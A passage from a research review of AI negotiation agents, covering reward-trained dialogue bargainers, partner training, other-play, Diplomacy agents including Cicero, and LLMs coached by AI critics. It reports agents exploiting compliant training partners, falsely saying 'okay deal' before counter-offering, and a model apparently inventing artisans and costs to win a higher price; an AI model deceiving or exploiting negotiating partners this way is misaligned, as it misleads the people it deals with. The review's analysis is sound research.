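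These results with people are better than those of the 2017 agents, but they are hard to interpret because Yarats and Lewis don't report the deal rate. Pairs of people averaged 6.64 points in this test, compared with 6.0 in the original dataset. The higher score would be consistent with averaging only completed deals. If so, the scores would not reflect any increase in walking away.

The new agent sent the same message twice in 1 percent of conversations, compared with 12 percent for an agent trained by the older method. The count includes only identical messages, not demands repeated in new words. Agents that used rollouts still opened counter-offers with a false "okay deal".

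*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) gave the agent a much larger set of learned moves. Each move consists of ten variables with twenty possible values each, giving about ten trillion combinations. Again, the reward changes only the choice of move and leaves the part that writes the sentence unchanged. The researchers compared this agent with a word-by-word agent that kept the alternating supervised updates of 2017.

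| Agent, against a simulated partner | Perplexity | Reward | Deal rate | Different messages used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, imitation | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Words, rewarded | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Learned moves, imitation | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Learned moves, rewarded | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-by-word agent earned slightly more, using five different messages across 200 test scenarios. It kept insisting on the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in, which the supervised updates had not prevented. The agent with learned moves used 202 different messages. It asked what the partner wanted, tried different offers and sometimes held out for an important item.

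The agent's perplexity still rose from 5.35 to 6.14, even though the part that writes sentences had not changed. The rise must therefore have come from what the agent chose to say, as the 2017 perplexity figures had already suggested.

Zhao and colleagues did not test these negotiators with people. They got their 87 percent deal rate with another compliant simulated partner, so it is not evidence that people would accept the terms. An agent that varies its wording is less tiresome to talk to but can still ask for too much.

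Other remedies from this period also work on the language alone. Lazaridou and colleagues froze a model that had learned to describe pictures, drew twenty descriptions from it, and used the reward only to learn which one to send. In a small test with a human speaker and listener, letting the speaker choose the human caption that best told two similar pictures apart was enough alone to raise the listener's accuracy to 97 percent, from 81 percent with a random caption. Lu and colleagues trained a copy of the agent on the reward, trained the original to imitate that copy, and repeated the cycle. Both methods keep the agent closer to human usage, but an agent trained against a partner that gives in too easily would still learn to demand too much.

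### Teaching the partner to refuse

Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, turned to the partner. They call the learning agent Alice and the partner Bob. As Alice explores, she makes moves that are rare in the human data, and a fixed Bob has never learned how to answer them. He may accept an outrageous demand simply because he has seen so few. Kwon and colleagues therefore kept updating him:

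1. Alice negotiates with Bob and learns from her scores.
2. The program finds the 500 negotiations that contain the moves Bob considered least likely.
3. An expert takes over Bob's side at those points and finishes the conversations.
4. Bob trains on the new examples, and Alice goes back to negotiating with him.

If Alice keeps pressing an unfair demand, Bob can now learn to refuse it, and the demand stops working. The expert in these experiments was a model trained on the full human dataset, while Alice and Bob started from a deliberately poor selection of repetitive dialogues. The agents also exchanged only moves, with no English.

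That last detail helps to separate stubbornness from language drift. In one printed example, an ordinary reward-trained Alice repeatedly asks for every item on the table until the talks fail and both sides score nothing. Her demands caused the failure, so protecting her grammar and vocabulary could not have prevented it. In the same scenario, the Alice who trained with the improving Bob asks for everything except one hat, and Bob agrees. The deal is lopsided, with 9 points for her and 2 for him.

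Across the simulated tests, ordinary reinforcement learning gave Alice the largest lead over her partner and the lowest deal rate. Mixing in supervised updates had the opposite effect and made her too agreeable. Training her with the improving Bob produced results between the two. The same order held when 101 people negotiated with each of the agents, although the people outscored all of them on average, including the expert. The original dataset evidently made people look like softer negotiators than they are. Participants rated the agent trained with the improving Bob and the agreeable agent among the fairest and most effective, and were most willing to let those two represent them. However, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did better against its partners than the agreeable one did.

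The benefit depended on the starting data. When Alice and Bob began with more varied dialogues, picking conversations at random for the expert worked better than picking the most surprising ones. Kwon and colleagues suggest that in that case the surprising conversations tended to be worse examples. They also tried adding a point to Alice's reward for each Pareto-optimal deal, which raised the deal rate but lowered the share of Pareto-optimal deals.

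### Selfish agents, fair agents and their partners

Kushal Chawla and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested the partner and the reward together in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*. They kept the word-by-word method of 2017 and borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to describe people who care about fairness. If the agent scores *x* and its partner scores *y*, the agent's reward is

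*U* = *x* − *a* × max(0, *y* − *x*) − *b* × max(0, *x* − *y*)

The second term penalizes falling behind the partner, and the third penalizes getting ahead. A selfish agent has *a* = *b* = 0, so only its own points count. For the fair agent, the researchers set both to 0.75. A deal that gives it 8 points and its partner 4 is then worth 8 − 0.75 × 4 = 5, less than the 6 it gets from an even 6–6 split. The fair agent also does better by refusing a deal that heavily favors its partner, since 3 points against 9 is worth −1.5 to it, which is worse than no deal.

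The researchers trained six agents, one for each combination of agent type and fixed partner. The partner was the usual imitation model, a selfish agent or a fair agent. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, and both sides got zero. The researchers then recruited people for about 100 conversations with each agent. The scores below count failed conversations as zero.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
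|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The selfish agent that trained with the imitation model is the standard design from 2017. Replacing its partner with a selfish one halved the failures, from 19.8 to 9.7 percent, and raised the person's average by about a point and a half. This is probably because the selfish partner would not give in, so the agent could no longer win by repeating itself and got nothing unless it found terms the partner would accept. A fair partner did not have this effect. In tests between the agents, selfish agents tended to exploit the fair ones, so a fair partner, like the imitation model, probably gave in during training.

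The agents' own scores did not differ reliably. The standard agent took more in its completed deals, 6.96 points against 6.54 for the one with a selfish partner, but failed talks erased that advantage. Compromise therefore reduced the agent's score little or not at all, and people gained considerably from it. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* recommends the selfish agent with the selfish partner, but the fair agents had fewer failures, similar scores and more satisfied human partners. The main argument for the selfish reward is that it produced the highest combined score, 12.09 points, but this was only slightly above the fair agents' best of 11.91.

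One conversation shows both the improvement and its limits. The person values the book at 10 points and the ball and hats at zero. The agent first asks for the book and the ball, then gives up the book and takes the ball and two of the three hats. It scores 7 and the person scores 10. The agent could have scored another point by taking the third hat, without lowering the person's score.

An agent trained with only one stubborn partner could learn to concede more than it needs to with people who are easier to deal with. The researchers therefore wanted to train with a variety of partners, but training became unstable when the partner was not fixed.

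### What current training has kept

Large language models already write fluent English, so they do not need a store of human sentences to keep them grammatical. Systems still separate the structured offer from the free text, though. The agent writes freely to its partner and enters the price or division in a separate field that a program can read, so researchers can measure its demands directly, however its wording changes. But in most current systems one model writes both the offer and the message, so the reward can still change the language.

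A second survivor is a penalty for moving too far from the original model's word probabilities, which Lazaridou and colleagues used in their picture game. Sullivan and Koller examine what such limits can achieve. They study models that write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and measure drift as

LD(π) = E[*D*(*P*(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))]

Here *P* is the distribution of human text and π is the model's, each given a prompt *x*. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the model gives little probability to things that people would write, and E averages over prompts. Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised fine-tuning keeps this quantity below a fixed limit, because the model must stay close to its examples. Rewarding the final answer sets no such limit, since the reasoning can take any form that leads to the right answer.

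They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as wording. A model that becomes certain of the right answer drifts from people, who sometimes get it wrong, even if it writes exactly as they do. The proof also doesn't show how much a given cap would lower the reward in practice. There is some evidence that the loss is real. Sullivan and Koller cite the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, who made its text more readable with a penalty for mixing languages and saw its performance fall.

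Training probably affects a negotiator's messages and its private reasoning differently. A fixed partner still helps to keep the messages clear, as it did in 2017, but it never receives the reasoning, and a reward for the deal does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Sullivan and Koller also found that separate training runs drifted in different directions, even with the same starting model and data.

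## 2018 to 2022: conventions that fail with unfamiliar partners

Separate training runs can settle on different terms for a deal as well as different wording. The Nash demand game has many equilibria, and two agents that learn together only have to agree on one of them. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers measured how well such agents do with partners from outside their training run. As remedies, they tried shuffling arbitrary labels during training and penalizing moves that people would be unlikely to make. Most of this work used games without natural language, so only some of it applies to agents that haggle in English.

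### Pairing agents from different runs

Suppose a researcher trains a buyer and a seller together to divide 10 points, then repeats the training from a different random start. In the first run, the buyer learns to demand 7 points and the seller 3. In the second, the buyer learns to demand 3 and the seller 7. The researcher then pairs each buyer with each seller and adds up each pair's points.

| | Seller 1 demands 3 | Seller 2 demands 7 |
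|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 demands 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Buyer 2 demands 3 | 6 | 10 |

Each run earns the full 10 in self-play. Mixed pairs earn nothing when they ask for too much and 6 when they ask for too little, so the cross-play average is only 3.

Training with both sellers would not necessarily help. Suppose a new buyer meets each of them half the time and can't tell them apart. If it demands 7, it gets 7 from seller 1 and nothing from seller 2, an average of 3.5. Demanding 3 always succeeds but earns only 3, and demanding 5 averages 2.5. The buyer therefore earns the most on average by demanding 7, even though half its negotiations fail.

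The buyer could do better if it knew which seller it was facing, and it might find out by talking to the seller. But a seller that gains from a higher price also gains from exaggerating the lowest price it will accept.

### Invented codes among selfish and prosocial agents

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents with no language would learn to tell each other anything useful while bargaining. Two neural networks played a version of the item-division game with peppers, cherries and strawberries. They took turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The researchers drew the turn limit at random, because with a known limit the first agent could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

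The agents had up to two channels for communicating. One showed the partner a binding offer with the exact division proposed. The other carried non-binding messages, which game theorists call cheap talk, written as strings of symbols with no preset meaning. When only the symbol channel was open, the agents still made proposals, but their partners couldn't see them. Selfish agents were rewarded for their own score, and prosocial agents for the sum of both scores. Both agents learned at the same time.

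Only the prosocial agents learned to use the symbols. They obtained 99 percent of the highest possible joint score with the symbols and 95 percent without communication. Selfish pairs obtained 75 percent with the symbols and 77 percent without communication. They mostly repeated a single symbol while each tried to claim the whole pool, and the agent that got it kept changing during training. Selfish pairs reached 87 percent when they had both the symbols and the proposal channel. In tests with the proposal channel alone, they started with large demands and then reduced them.

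The prosocial pairs also divided the work, with the second agent using the symbols to report its values and the first working out how to split the items. Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to infer the agents' values from the symbols. It identified the second agent's value for an item 81 percent of the time and the first agent's only 26 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

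A selfish listener has good reason to ignore claims that a selfish speaker can make without penalty, and a speaker who is ignored has no reason to be informative. Cao and colleagues point out that this fits earlier economic theory and suggest that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. Their experiment is too narrow to establish that. The agents had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a liar, and the researchers suspect that this contributed to the result. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) cites a similar failure among selfish agents in different games.

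Even the successful codes may have been private to each pair. In another experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten partners. In the only setting where the community made use of the symbols, the researchers ranked two-symbol combinations by how often each pair used them. The correlations between different pairs' rankings ranged from −0.22 to 0.27, although the same agent belonged to every pair. The rankings reflect frequency rather than meaning, but they show no sign of a common code that a newcomer could learn.

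This game is close to the bargaining in this report, except that its agents had to invent their language. Agents that negotiate in English already share a language with their partners, so the failure to create a code doesn't apply to them, but they have the same incentive to mislead. A formal offer of $150 commits the buyer, but a claim that it can't go higher doesn't, and the seller usually can't check that claim. The experiment also suggests that private codes are more likely between agents that share a reward than between agents rewarded only for their own side of the deal.

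### Other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, set out to train agents that could cooperate with a stranger without time to adapt. They illustrated the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers and always scores 1. But only arbitrary labels distinguish the nine levers, so a different run will usually settle on a different one. Agents from separate runs match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do much better if they all chose the 0.9-point lever, the only one that stands out.

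Other-play leads agents to that choice by changing what training maximizes:

π* = arg max E[*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and *J* is their expected joint score. The symbol φ is a relabeling drawn at random from all those that leave the rules and rewards unchanged, and E averages over these draws. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers and leaves the tenth in place. If an agent always pulls lever 4, the shuffle makes its partner equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the pair scores 0.11 on average. If the agent pulls the 0.9 lever, the pair scores 0.9 under every shuffle, so training now favors that lever.

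Hu and colleagues then applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other limited hints about color and rank. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a private convention in which a hint of "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. The five colors are interchangeable under the rules, so Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own random shuffle of the colors in every training game. A hint that one agent gives as blue might reach the other as red, so a code that depends on blue stops working. Agents can still use the hint to tell which cards share a color.

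The researchers trained twelve agents with each method and compared their scores when they played with their own training partners and when they played with one another. During training, some agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
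| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict the huge differences in cross-play. Card prediction helped even more than other-play, probably because it ties an agent's moves to facts about the cards. Training a population of agents together did not produce high cross-play scores.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points when paired with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Good results with similar agents can therefore greatly overstate how well an agent will do with people.

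Shuffling labels removes only conventions that depend on labels. One of the other-play agents used a hint of any color to mean "play the fifth card", which shuffling the colors could not change. Hu and colleagues also had to tell the program which labels were interchangeable. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) has agents learn suitable relabelings themselves and reports better cross-play in Hanabi.

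In bargaining over books, hats and balls, shuffling the items along with their values could stop two agents from learning that the first item on the list always goes to the first speaker. Shuffling would not help with the two runs at the start of this section. A lower price helps the buyer and hurts the seller, so no relabeling can swap a demand of 3 for a demand of 7 without changing the rewards. If the agents could not tell which role they had, a rule of always demanding 7 would fail against a copy of itself, and the best rule would be to demand 5. In a sale, though, each agent knows its role and can learn a different demand for each.

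Other-play also assumes that the players share one reward. In the lever game, neither player cares which of the equal levers they choose, but in bargaining, buyers prefer the convention from run 1 and sellers prefer the one from run 2. And it ignores what labels mean to people, who often use them to coordinate. Two people haggling over a sofa may settle on a round number simply because it stands out to both.

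### Self-play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. All players reveal their orders at the same moment. A unit can support an attack by another player's unit, but the support works only if it matches the other player's order exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

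Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 78 percent against top human players after a correction for luck. That version is zero-sum, the kind of game in which theory supports self-play.

In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. Players of equal strength who coordinated equally well would average one-seventh of the score, or 14.3 percent. One of the opponents, DipNet, imitates human moves. SearchBot adds planning to a model of human play.

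| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA did well among copies of itself, but SearchBot scored almost nothing against those copies. Against six SearchBots, DORA scored below average. It beat agents trained only by imitation, but those are weak players, and SearchBot scored more than twice as much against them as DORA did.

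The two DORA runs are the best evidence of private conventions. Both agents came from the same program, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain why each did so badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs reached different equilibria. For example, two allies have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and either arrangement works if both expect it.

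A mismatch of this kind should do less damage in a conversation between two people, who can ask what the other meant. Diplomacy also puts an outsider at a greater disadvantage, because the other six players can cooperate without it, while a buyer and a seller must either deal with each other or walk away.

### A penalty for leaving human play

If an agent has to deal with people, one solution is to keep its choices close to theirs. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, did this with a planning method called piKL. They first trained a model to imitate people, then had each player in the plan maximize

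*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ)

Here *u*(π) is the expected value of the player's strategy π, given what the others do, and τ is the human policy, the probability the imitation model gives each action. *D* is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the sum over actions of π(*a*) log[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)]. It is large when the agent often does things that people rarely do. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

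To find the best strategy, let *Q*(*a*) be the expected value of action *a*. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise *U*, so *Q*(*a*) − λ log[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)] must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

π(*a*) = τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. The agent starts from the human probabilities and shifts them towards actions with higher value, and an action that people never take keeps a probability of zero. Because *Q* depends on what the other players do, the program recalculates every player's strategy repeatedly and averages the results.

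The soft and firm partners from earlier in this report illustrate the effect on demands. Suppose people ask for 5 points 80 percent of the time and 8 points 20 percent of the time. The agent estimates the value of each demand with the soft partner, where asking for 5 earns 5.0 points on average and asking for 8 earns 6.4. It then meets the firm partner, where the same demands earn averages of 4.75 and 2.8.

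| λ | Chance of demanding 8 | Average with soft partner | Average with firm partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 6.4 | 2.8 |

With a strong penalty, the agent loses some points with its familiar partner but is protected from a bad estimate when it meets an unfamiliar one. The penalty can also make agents from separate runs behave more alike. In the two-run example, a strong enough penalty would pull both buyers towards whatever people usually demand.

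Jacob and colleagues found that in Diplomacy, their planner with a moderate penalty (λ = 0.1) predicted human moves about as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much. DORA's choices matched human orders only 29.1 percent of the time.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, researchers at Meta used the penalty during self-play training as well, keeping the human policy fixed. Their agent, Diplodocus, modeled other players as having a range of λ values, some of them close to human imitation, but chose its own moves with a low λ. An agent that started from a human-trained network and then learned without the penalty drifted away from human moves and scored 15 percent in a mixed group of programs, compared with 28 and 29 percent for two versions of Diplodocus.

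The researchers then ran 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people did not know which player was the program. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged scores of 27 and 26 percent over 50 games each. DORA averaged 13 percent, slightly below the 14.3 percent expected of an average player, and ranked 32nd among the 43 participants who had played at least five games.

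The tournament included an agent trained to do as well as possible against fixed models that imitate people, much like the reward-trained agents of 2017. It averaged 23 percent, too close to Diplodocus's score to tell them apart with standard errors of about 4 points. In the mixed group of programs, though, it scored only 18 percent. The researchers attribute part of Diplodocus's advantage to its overfitting less to the imitation model.

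### Cicero

Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, played the full game, in which players negotiate in private written messages before each move. It used the penalty in three places:

1. During self-play, the penalty kept the simulated players close to human behavior while Cicero learned how good each position was.
2. During a game, it helped Cicero predict the other players. The human policy now took the conversation into account, so a promise of support made that support more likely in the prediction, unless breaking the promise would pay much better.
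3. When Cicero chose its own move, it maximized *u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*), with λ = 0.003. This was a weaker penalty than it used for predicting others, so it could depart from a common human move that was a poor one.

In one position, Cicero offered England an end to their fighting. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85 percent probability that England would withdraw, and pulled its own fleet back. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted with about 90 percent probability that England would attack, and attacked first. When England asked it to leave two territories exposed, Cicero moved its fleet but kept its armies in place.

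The plan also determined what Cicero asked for. Cicero considered moves that its partner seemed likely to make and proposed the one best for itself. A separate language model put the plan into words. That model had learned only to imitate human messages, so the game's rewards never changed its English. Filters removed many messages that were nonsensical or contradicted the plan.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who weren't told it was a program. It averaged 25.8 percent of the score, while its opponents averaged 12.4 percent, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. This is strong evidence that a program trained partly by self-play can negotiate with unfamiliar people in ordinary language. But the games tested the whole system, so they don't show how much of the success came from the penalty.

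Cicero's rule for proposals would suit a two-party sale, where an agent could ask for the best price that the other side is likely to accept. Predicting that price would require records of people bargaining over similar goods, which are scarce, whereas Cicero's developers had almost 13 million messages from human games. Penalizing distance from human examples also preserves whatever habits those examples contain. In the books, hats and balls data, people appeared more willing to concede than they proved in later tests, so an agent held close to that data would concede too readily. Developers now commonly penalize distance from a language model's original behavior instead. This preserves the model's bargaining habits, which may differ from those of the people it will face.

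## 2023 to 2026: improving a negotiator with written AI criticism

Another way to preserve a language model's original behavior is to change its prompt and leave its weights alone. Large language models can learn a task from instructions and examples in their prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023) used this ability to coach a negotiator. After each game, an AI critic read the transcript and wrote advice, and the negotiator played again with the advice in its prompt.

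The advised players got better prices, but they closed fewer deals as the rounds went on. Later researchers replaced the critic with a scoring formula, which improved buyers' prices with almost no loss of deals.

### Haggling over a balloon

Fu and colleagues had one model sell a balloon to another. The seller always opened by asking $20, and the buyer always replied by asking for $10. The researchers fixed these lines because prices had varied too widely in their early trials. Each round had four steps:

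1. The two models bargain. A moderator model reads the last four rounds of conversation and labels the game as ongoing, a deal or no deal.
2. When the game ends, the critic reads the advised player's past games and past advice. It then writes three suggestions for getting a better price.
3. The program adds the suggestions to that player's prompt, along with the earlier transcripts.
4. The two models play again. The rival gets no advice and remembers nothing of the earlier games.

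The rival was always OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the critic was always the same model as the player it advised. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo bargained with a copy of itself, so most of the study is not self-play in the strict sense. The moderator was also GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers checked its judgments and found them right a little over 90 percent of the time. It was less accurate at recognizing failed talks than deals, so the deal rates are approximate.

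In one example, Anthropic's Claude Instant sold the balloon for $16. The critic told it to stress how rare the balloon was, build rapport and be willing to walk away. In the next game, the seller described the work of expert artisans, claimed that $15 would not cover its costs, and got $17. The rules that Fu and colleagues describe don't mention artisans or costs, so the model seems to have made both up. Other critics recommended textbook tactics. One advised a buyer to use the power of silence, and the buyer wrote "pause" between asterisks and then offered $13.

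### Prices after one round of advice

The researchers ran 500 games with each model to compare prices before and after a single round of advice. They also wrote ten suggestions of their own and gave the seller three, chosen at random.

| Seller | Price before advice | After AI advice | After random human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $16.26 | $17.03 | $16.83 |
| Claude Instant | $14.74 | $15.98 | $16.33 |
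| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.98 | $16.89 |

Buyers were harder to improve than sellers. Advice lowered the average price by $3.00 for GPT-4 and $1.20 for Claude 1.3, but by only $0.20 and $0.50 for the two weaker models. Small differences between these figures don't mean much. The gains given elsewhere in the paper for the two weaker sellers, $1.00 and $1.70, do not match the table.

Some models could not use the method. As a seller, Cohere's command model refused $10 and then agreed to $8. AI21's Jurassic-2 could play the game but did not use the advice, and sold for $11 in both rounds of the printed example. These models date from May 2023, so their failures are weak evidence of what later models can learn.

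The human advice worked about as well as the critic's, even though the program chose it without looking at the game. This makes it doubtful that the critic helped by diagnosing a player's mistakes. General bargaining tips may have been enough. Even the goal of beating the last price may have been enough, and the Claude Instant seller repeated that goal when it acknowledged its advice. Fu and colleagues did not test a player that had only its old transcript and that goal.

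A later experiment with people also suggests that the critic's advice is rather general. In *ACE* (Shea, Kallala and colleagues, 2024), 374 online participants bargained with a GPT-4 seller over a used car and then over a summer sublease. After the first negotiation, some received advice written by Fu's method, some received coaching from a program called ACE, and the rest received nothing. Those with Fu-style advice paid an average of $7,751 for the sublease, and those who received nothing paid $7,827, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

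The ACE group paid $7,528, a significant improvement. The researchers designed ACE with negotiation instructors, and it checks for specific errors. For example, it flags a counteroffer if the buyer has moved more than halfway towards the seller's price. It also rewrites the buyer's message to show a better one. Shea and colleagues report that Fu's method does improve language-model buyers, so advice that helps a model may not help a person.

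### Five rounds of advice

Fu and colleagues then ran 200 series of five rounds each. GPT-4 kept improving through all five, while most of the others leveled off after about three rounds and Claude Instant after one. Sellers' deal rates fell steadily as their prices rose, and buyers who pushed for lower prices also lost more deals. GPT-4 handled this trade-off best. As a buyer, it got lower prices than GPT-3.5 Turbo and closed deals more often. The 2017 agents had also closed fewer deals with people after reward training, although in this study no model's weights had changed.

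The seller's reply to the buyer's opening request for $10 also grew longer from round to round, for both GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Claude 1.3 wrote more than GPT-4 but got worse prices and fewer deals, which Fu and colleagues take as strong evidence that GPT-4's extra words were strategic. But GPT-4 may just have been the better bargainer, so the comparison doesn't establish this. A fairer test would compare long and short messages from the same model. The printed examples remain fluent, and longer messages are a much milder change than the garbled English of 2017.

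### What the balloon game can show about demands

The researchers wrote both opening lines, so the advice could only change how far and how quickly a player moved from its opening demand. When one critic recommended starting from a high anchor, the seller described the balloon as worth $25 but still asked for $20. The rising prices and falling deal rates therefore suggest that the players conceded less. The study can't show whether they would also have opened higher if the rules had allowed it.

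The game also had no reservation prices, so a failed deal has no stated cost, and the average price leaves failed deals out.

This matters because a higher price can leave a seller worse off. In the invented example below, the seller would accept as little as $10 and the buyer would pay up to $20.

| | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $15 | $17 |
| Deal rate | 95% | 65% |
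| Seller's expected gain | $4.75 | $4.55 |
| Buyer's expected gain | $4.75 | $1.95 |
| Expected surplus for both | $9.50 | $6.50 |

The price rises by $2, but the seller's expected gain falls by 20 cents and the two sides' combined expected gain falls by $3. If the seller's minimum were $12 instead, the same change would raise its expected gain from $2.85 to $3.25. Whether the advice helps the seller therefore depends on the seller's minimum, which the balloon game never specified. The combined gain falls in either case, because more deals fail and a failed deal produces no gain for either side.

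### A scoring formula in place of a critic

*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) gives the seller a cost and the buyer a maximum price. Its benchmark, BargainArena, covers nine kinds of goods, from cups to smartphones, in six types of market. In most of these markets the players may deceive each other, and some add a monopoly seller, installment payments, a seller with a bad reputation or a choice of several products. The seller's asking price is always above the buyer's maximum, so the buyer has to haggle.

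There is no separate critic. The buyer's prompt contains a formula for scoring a deal:

score = 1.0139 × CS + 0.8812 × NP + 1.1049 × AR

Consumer surplus (CS) is the buyer's share of the surplus. Negotiation power (NP) is the fraction of the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost that the buyer has closed. Acquisition ratio (AR) measures how similar the purchased product is to the one the buyer wanted, and equals 1 if they are the same. The highest possible score is 3, and a failed negotiation scores zero.

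The buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, so it has to guess. Suppose a seller asks $550 for a camera and the buyer can pay $500. If the buyer guesses that the camera cost the seller $400, a price of $450 would give the buyer half the surplus (CS = 0.5) and close two-thirds of the gap between the asking price and the guessed cost (NP = 0.67). The buyer uses these estimates to choose its next offer, and revises its guess as the seller responds. It therefore gets feedback during the negotiation, from numbers it calculates itself.

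To set the weights, Oh and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to read pairs of negotiations and pick the one that was better for the buyer. They then chose the weights that best predicted the answers, using

*P*(worker prefers deal 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score₁ − score₂))

On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the full score reached 0.80 and profit alone reached 0.68.

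*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same formula and weights. It calls the score MERIT and the benchmark AgoraBench, and adds newer models, figures for prices and profits, and a fine-tuned buyer.

### Human judgment and price

The only goal of Fu's critic was a better price. The MERIT formula can score a more expensive deal higher, because workers also cared about what the buyer got. Suppose a buyer with $500 wants a DSLR camera and can get it for $450, or can buy a film camera for $300. With the costs, asking prices and similarity values that Oh and colleagues list for cameras, the DSLR scores 2.20 and the film camera 1.99.

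The formula also gives the buyer a reason not to walk away. If the buyer accepts the DSLR at $500, its maximum, it gains no surplus but still scores 1.40, while no deal scores zero. Holding out for $450 is worthwhile only if the seller gives in at least 64 percent of the time. If the score counted only money, the buyer would lose nothing by holding out, even if the seller was unlikely to give in.

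The survey does not justify this strong preference for agreement, because it can't establish how much worse a failed negotiation is than a poor deal. Workers apparently compared completed deals with one another, and the fitting procedure uses only the difference between two scores, which would stay the same if every completed deal received the same bonus. Oh and colleagues assumed that failure was worth zero, which they note is standard in economics.

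"Human preference" also has a narrow meaning here. The workers judged each negotiation from the buyer's point of view, and nobody asked whether a seller would find the buyer fair or want to continue. The fairness reward in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* lowered an agent's score when it did much better than its partner. MERIT has no such penalty, so a buyer gets the highest score by taking the whole surplus.

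### Results with models from 2025

The 2026 paper compares the formula with an ordinary prompt that has the buyer write down its thoughts before each offer, and with a fixed schedule that raises the buyer's offer in even steps from half its maximum to the full amount. The seller in these tests was DeepSeek-V3.2, and each negotiation was over a single product. Profit is the buyer's maximum minus the price, or zero if the talks fail.

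| Buyer | Method | Deal rate | Average profit | MERIT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Ordinary prompt | 99.6% | $22.50 | 1.85 |
| GPT-5.1 | Fixed schedule | 50.4% | $25.10 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | Formula | 99.1% | $30.70 | 2.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ordinary prompt | 100% | $14.40 | 1.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed schedule | 12.2% | $6.30 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Formula | 99.8% | $24.10 | 1.87 |
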